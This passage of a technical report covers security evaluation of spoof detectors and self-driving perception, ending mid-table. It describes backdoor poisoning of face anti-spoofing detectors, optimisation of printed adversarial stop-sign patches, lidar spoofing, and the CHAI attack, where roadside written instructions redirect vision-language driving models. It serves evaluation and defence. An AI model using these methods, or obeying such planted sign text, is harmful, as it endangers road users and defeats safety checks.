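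BIO-iTC's overview of the toolboxes, last revised in October 2024, gives the test procedure. The evaluator recruits three people, enrols them on the device, makes three fakes from each person and presents each of the nine fakes ten times. If the device accepts a fake no more than once, it passes for that fake. If it accepts the fake twice, the evaluator presents it ten more times, and a third acceptance means failure. The device must pass for all nine fakes. BIO-iTC says that three acceptances exceed the 15% limit, although three in twenty is exactly 15%.

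The test is more reliable when several fakes work well than when only one does. Suppose that a fake has a true success rate of 15% and that presentations are independent. The device would still pass for that fake about 60% of the time, but if all nine fakes were equally good, it would pass the whole test only about 1% of the time. If only one fake is good and it works in 30% of presentations, the device still has about a 16% chance of passing for that fake.

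A device that passes moves on to penetration testing. The evaluator picks the fakes that came closest to success, improves them using research papers, and presents them as many times as possible within one week. The device fails if the improved fakes can reproducibly exceed the permitted rate.

This procedure is for AVA_VAN.1. For higher levels, BIO-iTC refers evaluators to ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020). Part 3 applies the Common Criteria to spoof detection, though some of its activities may not suit mobile devices. That part is being revised.

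### What a finite number of trials can show

Suppose a fake has an unknown probability *p* of success at each presentation, and *n* independent presentations all fail. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound on *p* at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 100 trials produce no success, the true success rate may still be about 3%, and if 300 trials produce none, it may still be about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and BIO-iTC's module mentions it for performance tests in which no error occurs. By this rule, a laboratory would need 30,000 independent comparisons without an error to show that a reader accepts strangers no more than 0.01% of the time. It can approach such numbers by comparing stored images of many fingers with one another, but it has to make and present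 fakes one at a time.

The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. If all 90 presentations in BIO-iTC's test fail, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.3%. But ten presentations of the same fake share whatever defects it has. If each fake either always works or never does, the evaluator has made only nine independent trials, and up to 28% of fakes made by that method might work. If the result depends entirely on whose finger the evaluator copied, there were only three trials and the bound is 63%. The uncertainty lies somewhere between these extremes, so a report that gives only the number of presentations can make a test look much stronger than it was.

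Even if the trials are independent, the bound applies only to the attack tested. The formula is valid only if the trials are a random sample of later attempts, but an attacker does not choose fakes at random. If the success rates of different fakes are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, a capable attacker looks for the fake with the highest rate. Three hundred failures with one fake limit *p*₁ to about 1% but put no limit on *p*₂. Testing more types of fake helps, but it gives no bound for untested types.

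A 2025 face recognition competition gave an example of this. *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (Biometric Update, 2025) reports that simple manipulations, such as covering parts of an image with a grid, consistently defeated the systems. The systems had already withstood more sophisticated attacks, which use a model's gradients to calculate small changes to the image. The competition tested face recognition models, not spoof detectors, but the difficulty for an evaluator is the same.

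### A draft standard for neural networks

In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 for comment. It describes statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, their ability to keep performing well when conditions change. The developer must first describe where the network will be used and which disturbances it should withstand. For a car's camera, these might include rain, low sun and a dirty lens. The developer then tests the network against each disturbance separately where possible, and against meaningful combinations of them.

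The draft would require the developer to set and justify a threshold before the assessment, so that the developer can't choose one after seeing the results. Depending on the method, the threshold applies to the drop in performance under disturbance, the share of failed tests, or the estimated probability that the network violates a stated property. The draft gives no numerical limits, whereas BIO-iTC sets limits of 15% or 7% for fakes.

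The rule for the share of failed tests also compares the measured rate directly with the threshold. Taken literally, it would let a network with no failures in 20 tests meet a 1% limit, although the network's true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The draft does call for test data that represent the intended use, which should discourage very small tests.

The draft covers attacks in only one short clause, which proposes measuring how often the network misclassifies inputs when an attack algorithm may change them by no more than a fixed amount, and names several common algorithms. ISO/IEC describes the draft's methods for estimating the probability of a violation as "not sound", meaning they can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none remain. The draft also does not rate the effort an attack needs, so an evaluator could use its measurements as evidence but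 would still have to search for attacks and score them.

### A backdoor in the spoof detector

Most recent methods for detecting fake faces use deep learning, so they depend on their training data. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. Their trigger was an image of a face shown on a screen. They used a technique developed for anonymising photographs to embed features of the trigger in pictures of live faces, barely changing how the pictures looked. They then replaced some of the live pictures in the training data with the altered ones, so the detector learned to accept the trigger as a live face.

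They tested two detectors on two public collections of videos. One detector, PatchNet, accepted the trigger every time in one test with a poisoning rate of 60%. Its average error on ordinary images fell slightly, from 2.56% to 1.98%, so a normal performance test would not have revealed the backdoor. The other detector, STDN, also accepted the trigger every time at a poisoning rate of 50%, but its average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%, which a careful developer might notice. The attack worked less well on the second collection, where it succeeded 43% of the time against PatchNet at a poisoning rate of 80%.

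Someone who contributes a few thousand pictures to a large collection could not reach these very high poisoning rates, but a company that supplies the whole training set could. The study also concerns faces, not fingerprints. Still, it shows that 300 error-free presentations of every fake in a toolbox would not rule out a backdoor.

### From a reader to a moving car

Much of the biometric procedure could work for a car's camera. Evaluators could agree on a toolbox of adversarial patches, with instructions for printing them and a fixed number of signs, distances and drives past each sign. They could set the permitted rate in advance and then spend a week improving the most successful patch. They could also update the toolbox as researchers publish new attacks, as BIO-iTC does with its own toolboxes. BIO-iTC generally expects a laboratory to use the version current when the evaluation starts.

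The permitted rates, however, depend on what happens after an error. At an acceptance rate of 15%, an attacker with five independent attempts has a 56% chance of unlocking a phone (1 − 0.85⁵), and with unlimited attempts would almost certainly succeed. BIO-iTC's module therefore relies on the phone to slow down repeated attempts and to act once failures pass a set number, for example by locking the user out and asking for a password. A moving car cannot stop reading signs after a suspicious result, and it has no password to fall back on. It can compare successive camera images, but the same patch appears in all of them, so thirty images may provide little more protection than one.

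Rejecting genuine inputs is also more dangerous on the road. An owner whose finger the reader rejects one time in twenty can try again. A car that dismissed one genuine stop sign in twenty as a possible fake would be dangerous even without an attacker, so its developer has much less room to reduce successful attacks by making the detector stricter. BSI's fingerprint profile also relies on an administrator to keep the lighting around the sensor within an acceptable range, which nobody can do for a public road.

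Finally, a fake finger imitates one person, while a patch on a sign is in view of every passing car. Even if the patch fooled only 1% of them, about ten in every thousand would misread the sign.

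## Altered traffic signs: when a misreading counts as a vulnerability

For an attack to work, a pattern on a road sign has to make the car's vision system keep misreading the sign as the car approaches. Researchers showed in 2017 that this is possible, at least against models they had trained themselves. Researchers have disagreed since then about how much it matters for real cars.

### Designing a pattern that survives the road

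Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out to make a model read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They had full knowledge of the model, so they could calculate how a change in any part of the picture would move the output towards that target. A program then improved the pattern step by step, looking for the change *δ* that gives the lowest value of

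λ‖*M*·*δ*‖ + NPS + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*·*δ*)), *y*ₜ)

*M* is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets the weight of this term. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. *J* measures how far the output of the model *f* is from the target *y*ₜ. The *x*ᵢ are pictures of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light, some photographed and some altered by computer. *T*ᵢ rotates and shrinks the pattern to match the sign in each picture. Averaging over the pictures penalises a pattern that works from only one position.

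To choose the areas, the team first ran the calculation with the pattern allowed to cover the whole sign, but with a preference for changes concentrated in a few places. This showed where the model was most sensitive. They then ran it again with a mask that confined the pattern to those places, in shapes that look like graffiti or abstract art. They printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it on a real stop sign.

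The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away, and filmed it with a phone from a car driving at up to 20 mph. An image counted as a success only if the model read the unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions. Black and white stickers made the model read the sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. Stickers imitating graffiti words worked from only 10 positions. Against a second model, abstract stickers worked from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

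These results are now mainly of historical interest. The team built both classifiers for the purpose, one of which could distinguish only 17 kinds of sign, and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the intended speed limit in 70% of cases against one model and 60% against the other. A car also needs a detector, which must find the sign in the whole scene before naming it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data from the same team and reached the conclusion in its title, although Eykholt and colleagues later reported an improved attack that fooled detectors.

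### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader. The altered speed limit signs, designed without access to the car's model, consistently misled the system in real driving. The attack was tested on only one system, so the results did not show how common the problem was.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested published attacks on four commercial car models in 30 combinations, of which 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. That rate equals two in thirty, so the remaining two combinations must have worked every time. The published attacks therefore threaten certain functions of certain cars, but nobody can predict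 which from the results on research models.

One probable reason is a design that the study calls spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it commonly remembers the sign until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore hide it in every frame until the car has passed. If frames are independent and a patch hides the sign in 90% of them, the chance that it hides the sign in 30 frames in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there. If the system accepts a false sign in only 5% of frames, and one frame is enough for the sign to be remembered, the chance that this happens within 30 frames is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. An evaluator who compared only the rates per frame would rank these two attacks in the wrong order.

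Memory may not be the whole explanation, since a pattern designed on a research model also has to work on the different model the carmaker installed. The tests were also limited, because the cars drove at 5 mph and each combination got only three runs. A car takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 40 metres before a sign at 5 mph, and about 3 seconds at 30 mph. The slower car has six times as many frames in which to detect a hidden sign, so some of the failed attacks might do better at normal speed. Three failures in three runs are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, by the formula used earlier for fingerprint trials.

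### Label, state and action

An evaluator can measure an attack's effect at three points. The model can give a wrong label for one frame. The perception system, which combines many frames, can hold a wrong state, such as that there is no stop sign ahead. The vehicle can take a wrong action, such as driving over the stop line.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested stop-sign attacks on detectors and then in simulated driving. They printed full-size signs with published attack patterns, filmed them by the roadside from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each of four detectors found the sign in each distance band. They then fed these rates into a driving simulator, in which a car with ordinary tracking, planning and control software approached a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

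The most effective pattern succeeded in 71.2% of frames. Yet none of the patterns made the car cross the line at speeds where it stopped correctly for an unaltered sign. This is mostly due to the tracking software. With the settings of Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system, the tracker drops an object only after six consecutive frames without a detection. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the patterns caused a miss in only 9.6% of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of a miss in all of any given six consecutive frames is below one in a million.

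The figure of 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 15 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, in 76.2% of frames against 71.3%. HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a software package for testing models, distinguishes "robust" performance, which covers all samples under attack, from "adversarial" performance, which covers only those that the model got right beforehand. Eykholt and colleagues had used the second, stricter count. A laboratory report is hard to use if it gives a success rate without specifying which samples are included.

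Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to account for the car's motion and stopping distance. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears in the image at size *s* = *Lf*/*D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames that show the sign at size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so the sign is small in most frames. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally. Wang and colleagues weighted each size by how often it occurs and concentrated on distances between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose by about 70 percentage points on average, to between 10% and 100% depending on the detector and speed.

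The result also depends on the rest of the vehicle. With Apollo's tracking settings at 35 mph, one of the original patterns made the car cross the line in 20% of runs when it braked gently and in none when it braked hard. Published attacks that fool the detector can still change how the vehicle drives. A patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from detectors led to simulated collisions with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs before the redesign and 82% after it.

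| Effect | What the evaluator records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Share of frames with the wrong output | 84.8% of frames from a moving car (Eykholt and colleagues) |
| Wrong state | Whether the system misses a sign, or keeps a false one, as the car passes | 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) |
| Wrong action | Whether the vehicle crosses the line, turns or fails to brake | None with the original stop-sign patterns, 10% to 100% with redesigned ones, in simulation (Wang and colleagues) |

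Most researchers still test only whether the system mislabels the sign. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on perception and sensor fusion, found that researchers mainly validate attacks on single components.

### Light, lasers and printed commands

Newer attacks on cameras often use light instead of stickers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes several. Reflecting sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Because a camera exposes an image row by row, flickering LEDs can produce stripes in it that people do not see. Reflective patches look harmless by day and mislead a sign reader only when headlights shine on them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) added an infrared display that the attacker can reprogram and switch on when a chosen car approaches. Its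 physical tests covered 12 models and a range of distances and display sizes. Success rates were high, but the tests measured misclassification by sign readers, not the behaviour of a car.

Checking the camera against lidar is a natural defence, but lidar can be attacked too, and the evidence for this comes closer to showing an effect on a whole vehicle. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that finds a car's lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor and fires laser pulses that overwrite the genuine reflections. It could aim at a car from 110 metres away. At 60 km/h it removed an object from the lidar's view in at least 96% of attempts, down to a distance of 20 metres, which the team took as the braking distance. Some recent lidars code their pulses to distinguish their own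 reflections from other light. A variant of the attack that used the lidar's scan timing worked even on these, down to 40 metres.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a real vehicle driving under Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and it crashed into a mock car. They ran that removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. They showed the sensor failing at city speed in separate runs, so no single run showed a crash at that speed. Whether one would occur depends on conditions that *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out for such attacks. The lidar must outweigh the other sensors in the fusion software, and the attack must continue without much interruption while the car is already close to the object.

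Other attacks need less equipment. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect lidar beams. The mirrors created phantom obstacles or hid real ones, and disturbed Autoware's detection. Those tests used one family of lidar, at low speed and in dry weather. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked the software that works out the car's position by comparing lidar measurements with a map. On real ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in all three algorithms tested.

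The evidence for attacks on camera and lidar at once is uneven. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that a team in 2021 used 3D-printed objects that misled both sensors to evade several fusion-based detectors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes projecting a false object into both sensors with an infrared laser and electromagnetic interference, but its experiment inserted the attack's expected effects into recorded data. This tests the fusion software assuming the physical attack works. An evaluator could not use the experiment to rate the effort the attack requires, because nobody had yet carried it out with physical equipment.

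Some experimental robots and cars now use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. These models can be attacked in a different way, because they may follow instructions written on a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put up signs with plain written instructions and used a program to optimise their wording and appearance. The attack needed no access to the model's weights. It succeeded in 81.8% of cases against DriveLM, a driving model, in 72.8% against a simulated drone choosing where to land, and in at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. In one example, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign saying "Proceed", but drove on when the word appeared in different colours.

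Here the model reads the sign correctly but obeys it even though it has no authority, so a test that only checks whether the model labels signs correctly would miss the mistake. The same mistake can occur without an attacker. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a model told to drive ahead turned right because of a roadside "TURN RIGHT" billboard, and in another test it ignored a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

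### Two ways to define a vulnerability

It is not obvious whether security evaluators or safety engineers should deal with an advertisement that can send a car the wrong way. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) start from the broad definition used by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a programming mistake, a design decision or a change in the environment. A misreading can therefore count as a vulnerability even if nobody finds a faulty line of code in the sign reader. For example, if the policy is that outsiders must not be able to hide a stop sign from the car, and a patch on the sign hides it, the car has a vulnerability.

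Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in trained models received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The catalogue's rules in 2020 left much to judgement. An issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, should count if the organisation that assigns the entry finds that it violates the product's security policy, and may count if a report shows only some negative impact. The catalogue had long included ordinary bugs in machine-learning software, such as a buffer overflow in TensorFlow. Adversarial examples fit less well because they affect trained models in general, much as a weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every product that uses it. A separate entry for each car model would give buyers little useful information, and there may be no patch to install.

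On the opposing view, a missed sign is a limit of performance, like poor braking on ice, and is a matter for safety engineering unless an attacker can exploit it. Every recogniser makes errors, and designers must already build cars that cope with missing and misleading signs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and people wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

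When a patch is designed to hide a stop sign, both views count the misreading as a vulnerability because an attacker causes it on purpose. The evaluator only has to decide whether the vulnerability is exploitable or residual.

If mud thrown up by lorries makes the car miss the sign, nobody has attacked anything, and a safety engineer would record a performance limit. Under the policy definition, however, a vulnerability exists if the conditions allow a violation, even if none has taken place. If a brown smear across two letters is enough, anyone can apply one by hand. Those who hold the performance view must also accept this as a vulnerability once someone shows that the smear works reliably. Smearing the sign would then be among the easiest attacks possible, since it takes neither expertise nor equipment.

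Someone who sprays graffiti on a sign damages it deliberately, but probably without a thought for the car. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to pass for graffiti, so an investigator with a photograph of the misread sign might be unable to tell vandalism from an attack. The intention behind a particular sign is therefore a poor basis for classifying the weakness. A better test is whether an attacker of the assumed strength could produce the same error at will, and whether the error violates a protection claimed in the security target.

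The two views still differ on attacks that cause harm without danger. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which another vehicle continually influences a victim's camera-based driving software until the victim follows a route the attacker has chosen. Both vehicles drive normally throughout. The physical test used a Donkey Car, a small model car. A safety assessment that checks for collisions and traffic violations would find neither, but a passenger taken to the wrong destination has good reason to call this a security failure.

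The wording of the security target therefore matters a great deal. A camera supplier does not control the brakes, so it can only make a claim about labels or states. Only a carmaker can claim that an altered sign will not cause the car to fail to stop at a junction, and the TOE would then have to include planning, control and perhaps a map that records the stop line. A developer could also assume in the security target that road signs are intact and unaltered, which would exclude the patch, the mud and the graffiti from the evaluation. The certificate would be formally correct, but no buyer could ensure that the assumption holds on a public road.

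### Do worst cases matter?

Much of this research reports the most damaging input that a program could find. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* objects that real attackers have easier options, such as covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it down, which require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light. Giulio Rossolini, in an abstract for the TAIC Workshop's *Workshop Program*, argues more generally that safety depends on how probable failures are and how they affect the whole system, and that one extreme case establishes neither. Rossolini still values adversarial attacks for exposing local weaknesses in a model, but not as a universal test of safety.

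The experiments support the claim about the whole system. An attack that succeeded in 71.2% of frames caused no violations, and 28 of 30 combinations failed on commercial cars. Someone who had read only the original papers would have badly overestimated the danger.

The probability of a misreading is a good guide to the risk from accidents but a misleading one for attacks. Suppose that one smudge in 100,000 makes a certain car miss a stop sign. If smudges come from weather and traffic, the car may never encounter that one. But an attacker can search for it by computer and paint it on a sign at a busy junction, where every passing car of that model will encounter it. The one-in-100,000 figure then affects only how long the search takes, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to try and how well the best pattern they find works.

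Even for accidents, the probabilities are hard to obtain. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that methods for estimating the chance of failure usually assume a known distribution of disturbances, which developers rarely have. It proposes learning a pessimistic distribution from data instead. This guards against optimistic assumptions about the weather, but an attacker can still choose a disturbance that is rare under any such distribution.

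*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a tool for testing robustness, rates the assumption that average robustness approximates worst-case safety as high-risk. It cites results in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing while the average improved. It gives the same rating to the assumption that a fixed set of attacks represents safety, because new attacks regularly defeat models that had withstood the old set. In Wang and colleagues' main test, for example, none of the published stop-sign patterns they had selected made the simulated car cross the line. When they designed patterns for the car's tracker and braking distance, as a determined attacker would, many of its runs ended in a violation.

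The argument about the bag is weaker in a security evaluation because, under the Common Criteria, the easiest successful attack decides whether a product passes. An easier way to hide the sign therefore counts against the car. Other drivers also notice a covered sign and the road authority removes the bag, whereas an infrared display can target one car and leave nothing for anyone to see. The draft ISO/IEC 25959 is the place to settle how many points such differences should be worth.

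An evaluator can satisfy both sides by searching for the worst pattern and judging the result only by what the vehicle does. This is difficult at full scale. Sato and colleagues kept their vehicle at 5 km/h so that the crash would not damage the site, and a laboratory testing a car at 60 km/h would face the same problem whenever an attack succeeded. For normal speeds, evaluators will probably have to feed measurements from real roads into a simulator, as Wang and colleagues did, and then justify the simulator's accuracy.

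## ISO/IEC 25959: rating the effort of attacks on image recognition

A laboratory that finds a working patch for a stop sign still has to rate the effort the attack takes, since that score determines whether the product fails. ISO/IEC 25959, a draft standard, would provide a table for this by adapting the Common Criteria's attack potential table to image recognition that uses deep learning. Its scope includes autonomous driving, face recognition and video surveillance. The new table is not public yet, but the project proposal, ISO/IEC's *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, explains why evaluators need one and how it should differ from the Common Criteria table.

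### From a study to a working draft

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (WG 3), the working group that maintains the Common Criteria standard, began studying the evaluation of AI products in April 2024. The study has led to two projects so far, ISO/IEC 25959 and ISO/IEC 26160, according to the group's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026). In September 2025 the group appointed six editors for 25959. *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025* (2025) set deadlines of 21 November for the editors to write a first working draft and 30 January 2026 for other experts to comment on it.

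The project editor is Naruki Kai of Japan's Innovation Platform Agency. WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) lists six co-editors from Japan, South Korea, China and the US. In it, WG 3 also asks experts to send further attack scenarios by May and sets deadlines of 12 June for an updated draft and 31 July for comments on that draft.

ISO lists the project at stage 20.60, the end of a comment period on a working draft. A committee draft, a draft international standard and a final vote normally follow. WG 3 allowed 13 months between the first committee draft and publication for another of its projects. At that pace, ISO/IEC 25959 is unlikely to appear before 2028.

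Co-editor Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, a Japanese telecommunications laboratory, reported on the work at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome on 1 October 2026. According to the abstract, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), eight national standards bodies supported the project, and the team had grown to eight editors, who were still developing attack scenarios. The talk also covered large language models and AI agents. The draft's scope allows for use outside image recognition, but the scores may not carry over easily, because an attack such as hiding an instruction in a web page doesn't require a printer or a test car.

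### Too many papers for one laboratory

For deep learning, the public sources that a laboratory must search are mostly research papers. ISO/IEC's proposal counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, 613 with "poisoning attacks" and 568 with "deep learning privacy". For "buffer overflow", a classic programming mistake that lets an attacker write beyond the memory set aside for some data, the count for the same years is only 57. At ten minutes each, the 3,931 papers on deep learning would take an evaluator about 655 hours, or 16 working weeks, while a whole low-assurance evaluation is supposed to take a few months.

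The comparison with buffer overflows is a little unfair. Buffer overflows are old and well understood, so researchers have less reason to write papers about them, and new cases appear in vulnerability catalogues that a laboratory can search by product name. Adversarial patches are rarely listed there. A laboratory that read only security bulletins and mailing lists, the minimum at the two lowest levels, would probably learn very little about attacks on a sign reader.

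ISO/IEC proposes using attack potential as a filter, so that a laboratory can set aside any paper whose attack needs more effort than the assumed attacker can make. The generic table is a poor filter because it contains nothing specific to deep learning. If a paper reports that an attack took 10,000 queries to the model, the evaluator has to guess how many points to assign. The smart-card industry had a similar problem and wrote its own version of the table. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) argues more generally that conventional risk assessment methods cannot handle the particular threats to machine learning.

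ISO/IEC also hopes that researchers will state the value of each factor in their papers. This would save laboratories a lot of work. But researchers have a reason to make their attacks look easy, so an evaluator would have to check the values before using them to exclude anything.

Other groups have approached the sorting problem differently. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2023) arranges published attack methods in a matrix, derives attack scenarios from it and combines them in a tree. It reports a trial of this method on three image recognition systems. A laboratory could use such a tree to find routes it has not tested. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) rates how easy an attack is by time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. These are so close to the five factors of the Common Criteria that the choice of factors seems reasonable.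 Deciding how many points each value should get is harder.

The proposal's other objection is that the generic table has four levels of attack potential, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three assurance levels. This objection is weaker, because the EUCC already assigns each AVA_VAN level to either "substantial" or "high". But that assignment causes a problem for trained models, as the worked example below shows.

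### Rereading the five factors

ISO/IEC wants the new table to use researchers' existing terms: white-box or black-box access, computing time, the minimum number of queries and how noticeable the alteration is. The proposal gives no point values for them and does not specify exactly which factor each belongs to. Even the most natural ways of assigning them to factors raise some difficulties.

**Elapsed time.** Designing a patch takes computing time, which researchers usually report in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. A job of 240 GPU hours takes one processor ten days, which is worth 2 points in the generic table. An attacker who rents a hundred processors finishes in under two and a half hours and gets 0 points. The generic table has no factor for the money spent on renting, and the processors also add 0 points if they count as standard equipment.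 Without a rule on where computing belongs, one evaluator may count it under time, another under equipment and a third not at all.

**Expertise.** In a patch attack, a layman might print a finished design, a proficient attacker might run public code on new images, and an expert might devise a new method to defeat a particular defence. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) adds that the degree of automation determines how much manual work an attack takes. Once someone has packaged a method as a program, using it can take much less expertise than inventing it did.

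**Knowledge of the product.** The evaluator has to find out how an attacker would get information about the product, because white-box access does not always require secret knowledge. If a carmaker uses a detector whose weights anyone can download, full knowledge of it scores 0 points. If the carmaker trained the detector in-house, the same knowledge might score 7 or 11. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) scores published camera attacks with the feasibility rating from the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which uses the same five factors. It takes the knowledge score from the threat model in each paper, so it roughly counts black-box attacks as needing public knowledge and white-box attacks as needing secret knowledge. However, you cannot tell from a paper about a research model how an attacker would get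 the same information about a carmaker's product.

**Window of opportunity** covers access to the product, so the number of queries counts here. The access needed for a given number of queries depends on how the attacker gets an answer from the product. Suppose an attacker shows pictures of signs to a car's camera and reads the result from the dashboard, at five seconds a picture. Ten thousand queries take about 14 hours, and access of less than a day counts as "easy" in the generic table (1 point). A hundred thousand queries take almost six days, which counts as "moderate" (4 points). If the attacker has to drive past a real sign for each query, at two minutes a pass, 10,000 queries take about two weeks of nonstop driving.

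The 2024 camera study rates opportunity by the distance at which researchers tested each attack. Papers usually report this distance, but it can be misleading. An attacker has to walk up to a sign to put a sticker on it, even if the sticker then works on cars 12 metres away. A laser operator can stay by the roadside and never touch the sign or the car. The score should depend on where the attacker must go and how long they can stay there unnoticed.

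**Equipment.** A patch needs an ordinary computer and a printer, which are standard equipment. The roadside device that Sato and colleagues built to attack lidar would count as specialised or bespoke.

The visibility of an alteration does not fit well under any of the five factors. A bright sticker that passes for graffiti can stay on a road sign for weeks, while a large unfamiliar pattern may soon bring a repair crew. Visibility therefore limits how long the attack lasts, which belongs under window of opportunity. But a less noticeable patch is usually also harder to design, because the design program has fewer changes to choose from, so an attacker may have to spend more time designing a patch that will stay in place longer.

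These terms best suit attacks on a model's input. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* sorts attacks into 12 types across four surfaces: training, model, input and output. Someone who poisons a training set may need no queries, and the window of opportunity closes when the developer stops collecting data. The editors' scenarios will have to cover such attacks separately for the table to rate them.

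### Three levels of risk

The proposal describes three situations and the attacks a laboratory should concentrate on in each:

| Risk to users | Example | Main attacks to test | Attacks that need little or no attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use that is not critical to security | Black-box attacks by someone who knows little or nothing about the product | Attacks that train a model to produce adversarial examples or patches |
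| Significant | Automated checkout that recognises drinks and other goods | Physical attacks already demonstrated in the real world, such as a patch that makes an expensive item pass for a cheap one | Slight changes to digital image files |
| High | Object detection for autonomous driving | White-box attacks, especially those that have broken similar defences; promising digital attacks, adapted to work physically | None named |

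At the highest level, the laboratory assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the details of any defence. It makes this demanding assumption because a developer can easily build a defence that stops only the published attacks. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* warns that such defences may give a false sense of security, because an attacker who learns how one works can change the attack to get around it. *Security Testing of AI*, a report from the European standards body ETSI, also treats tests that need full knowledge as a separate group. Most of these tests use the model's gradients, which show how each pixel influences the output.

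The laboratory must then make promising digital attacks work under real camera angles and lighting. In 2017, it took a research team, Eykholt and colleagues, to do this for their stickers. A laboratory that must repeat such work for each new defence will be doing research within the fixed budget and deadline of a commercial evaluation.

Concentrating on sophisticated attacks could also lead a laboratory to miss easier ones, although the verdict still depends on the easiest attack that succeeds. A laboratory could spend two months on white-box patches for a car's camera and never try reflecting sunlight onto a sign with a mirror. The proposal's focus on sophisticated attacks should not excuse laboratories from trying easy ones first.

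At the lowest level, the proposal excludes attacks that require training a model, because this attacker is supposed to know little about deep learning. The exclusion stops making sense once someone puts a finished patch online, because the attacker can then print it without training anything.

### An illustrative score for a stop-sign patch

The scores below are illustrative because they use the generic table from the 2022 edition. Suppose a carmaker claims in its security target that an altered stop sign will not make the car drive through a junction, and a laboratory finds a patch that makes the car do so. Assume for now that the patch works every time.

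The first attacker has public code and no inside knowledge, spends two weeks designing patches on a freely available detector, then prints them and tests them in a hired car in less than a day. The second has full access to the carmaker's own model, including its defence against patches, and spends a month designing a patch for it. This information counts as sensitive because only particular teams at the carmaker have it.

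| Factor | Public code, no inside knowledge | Full access to the model |
|---|---|---|
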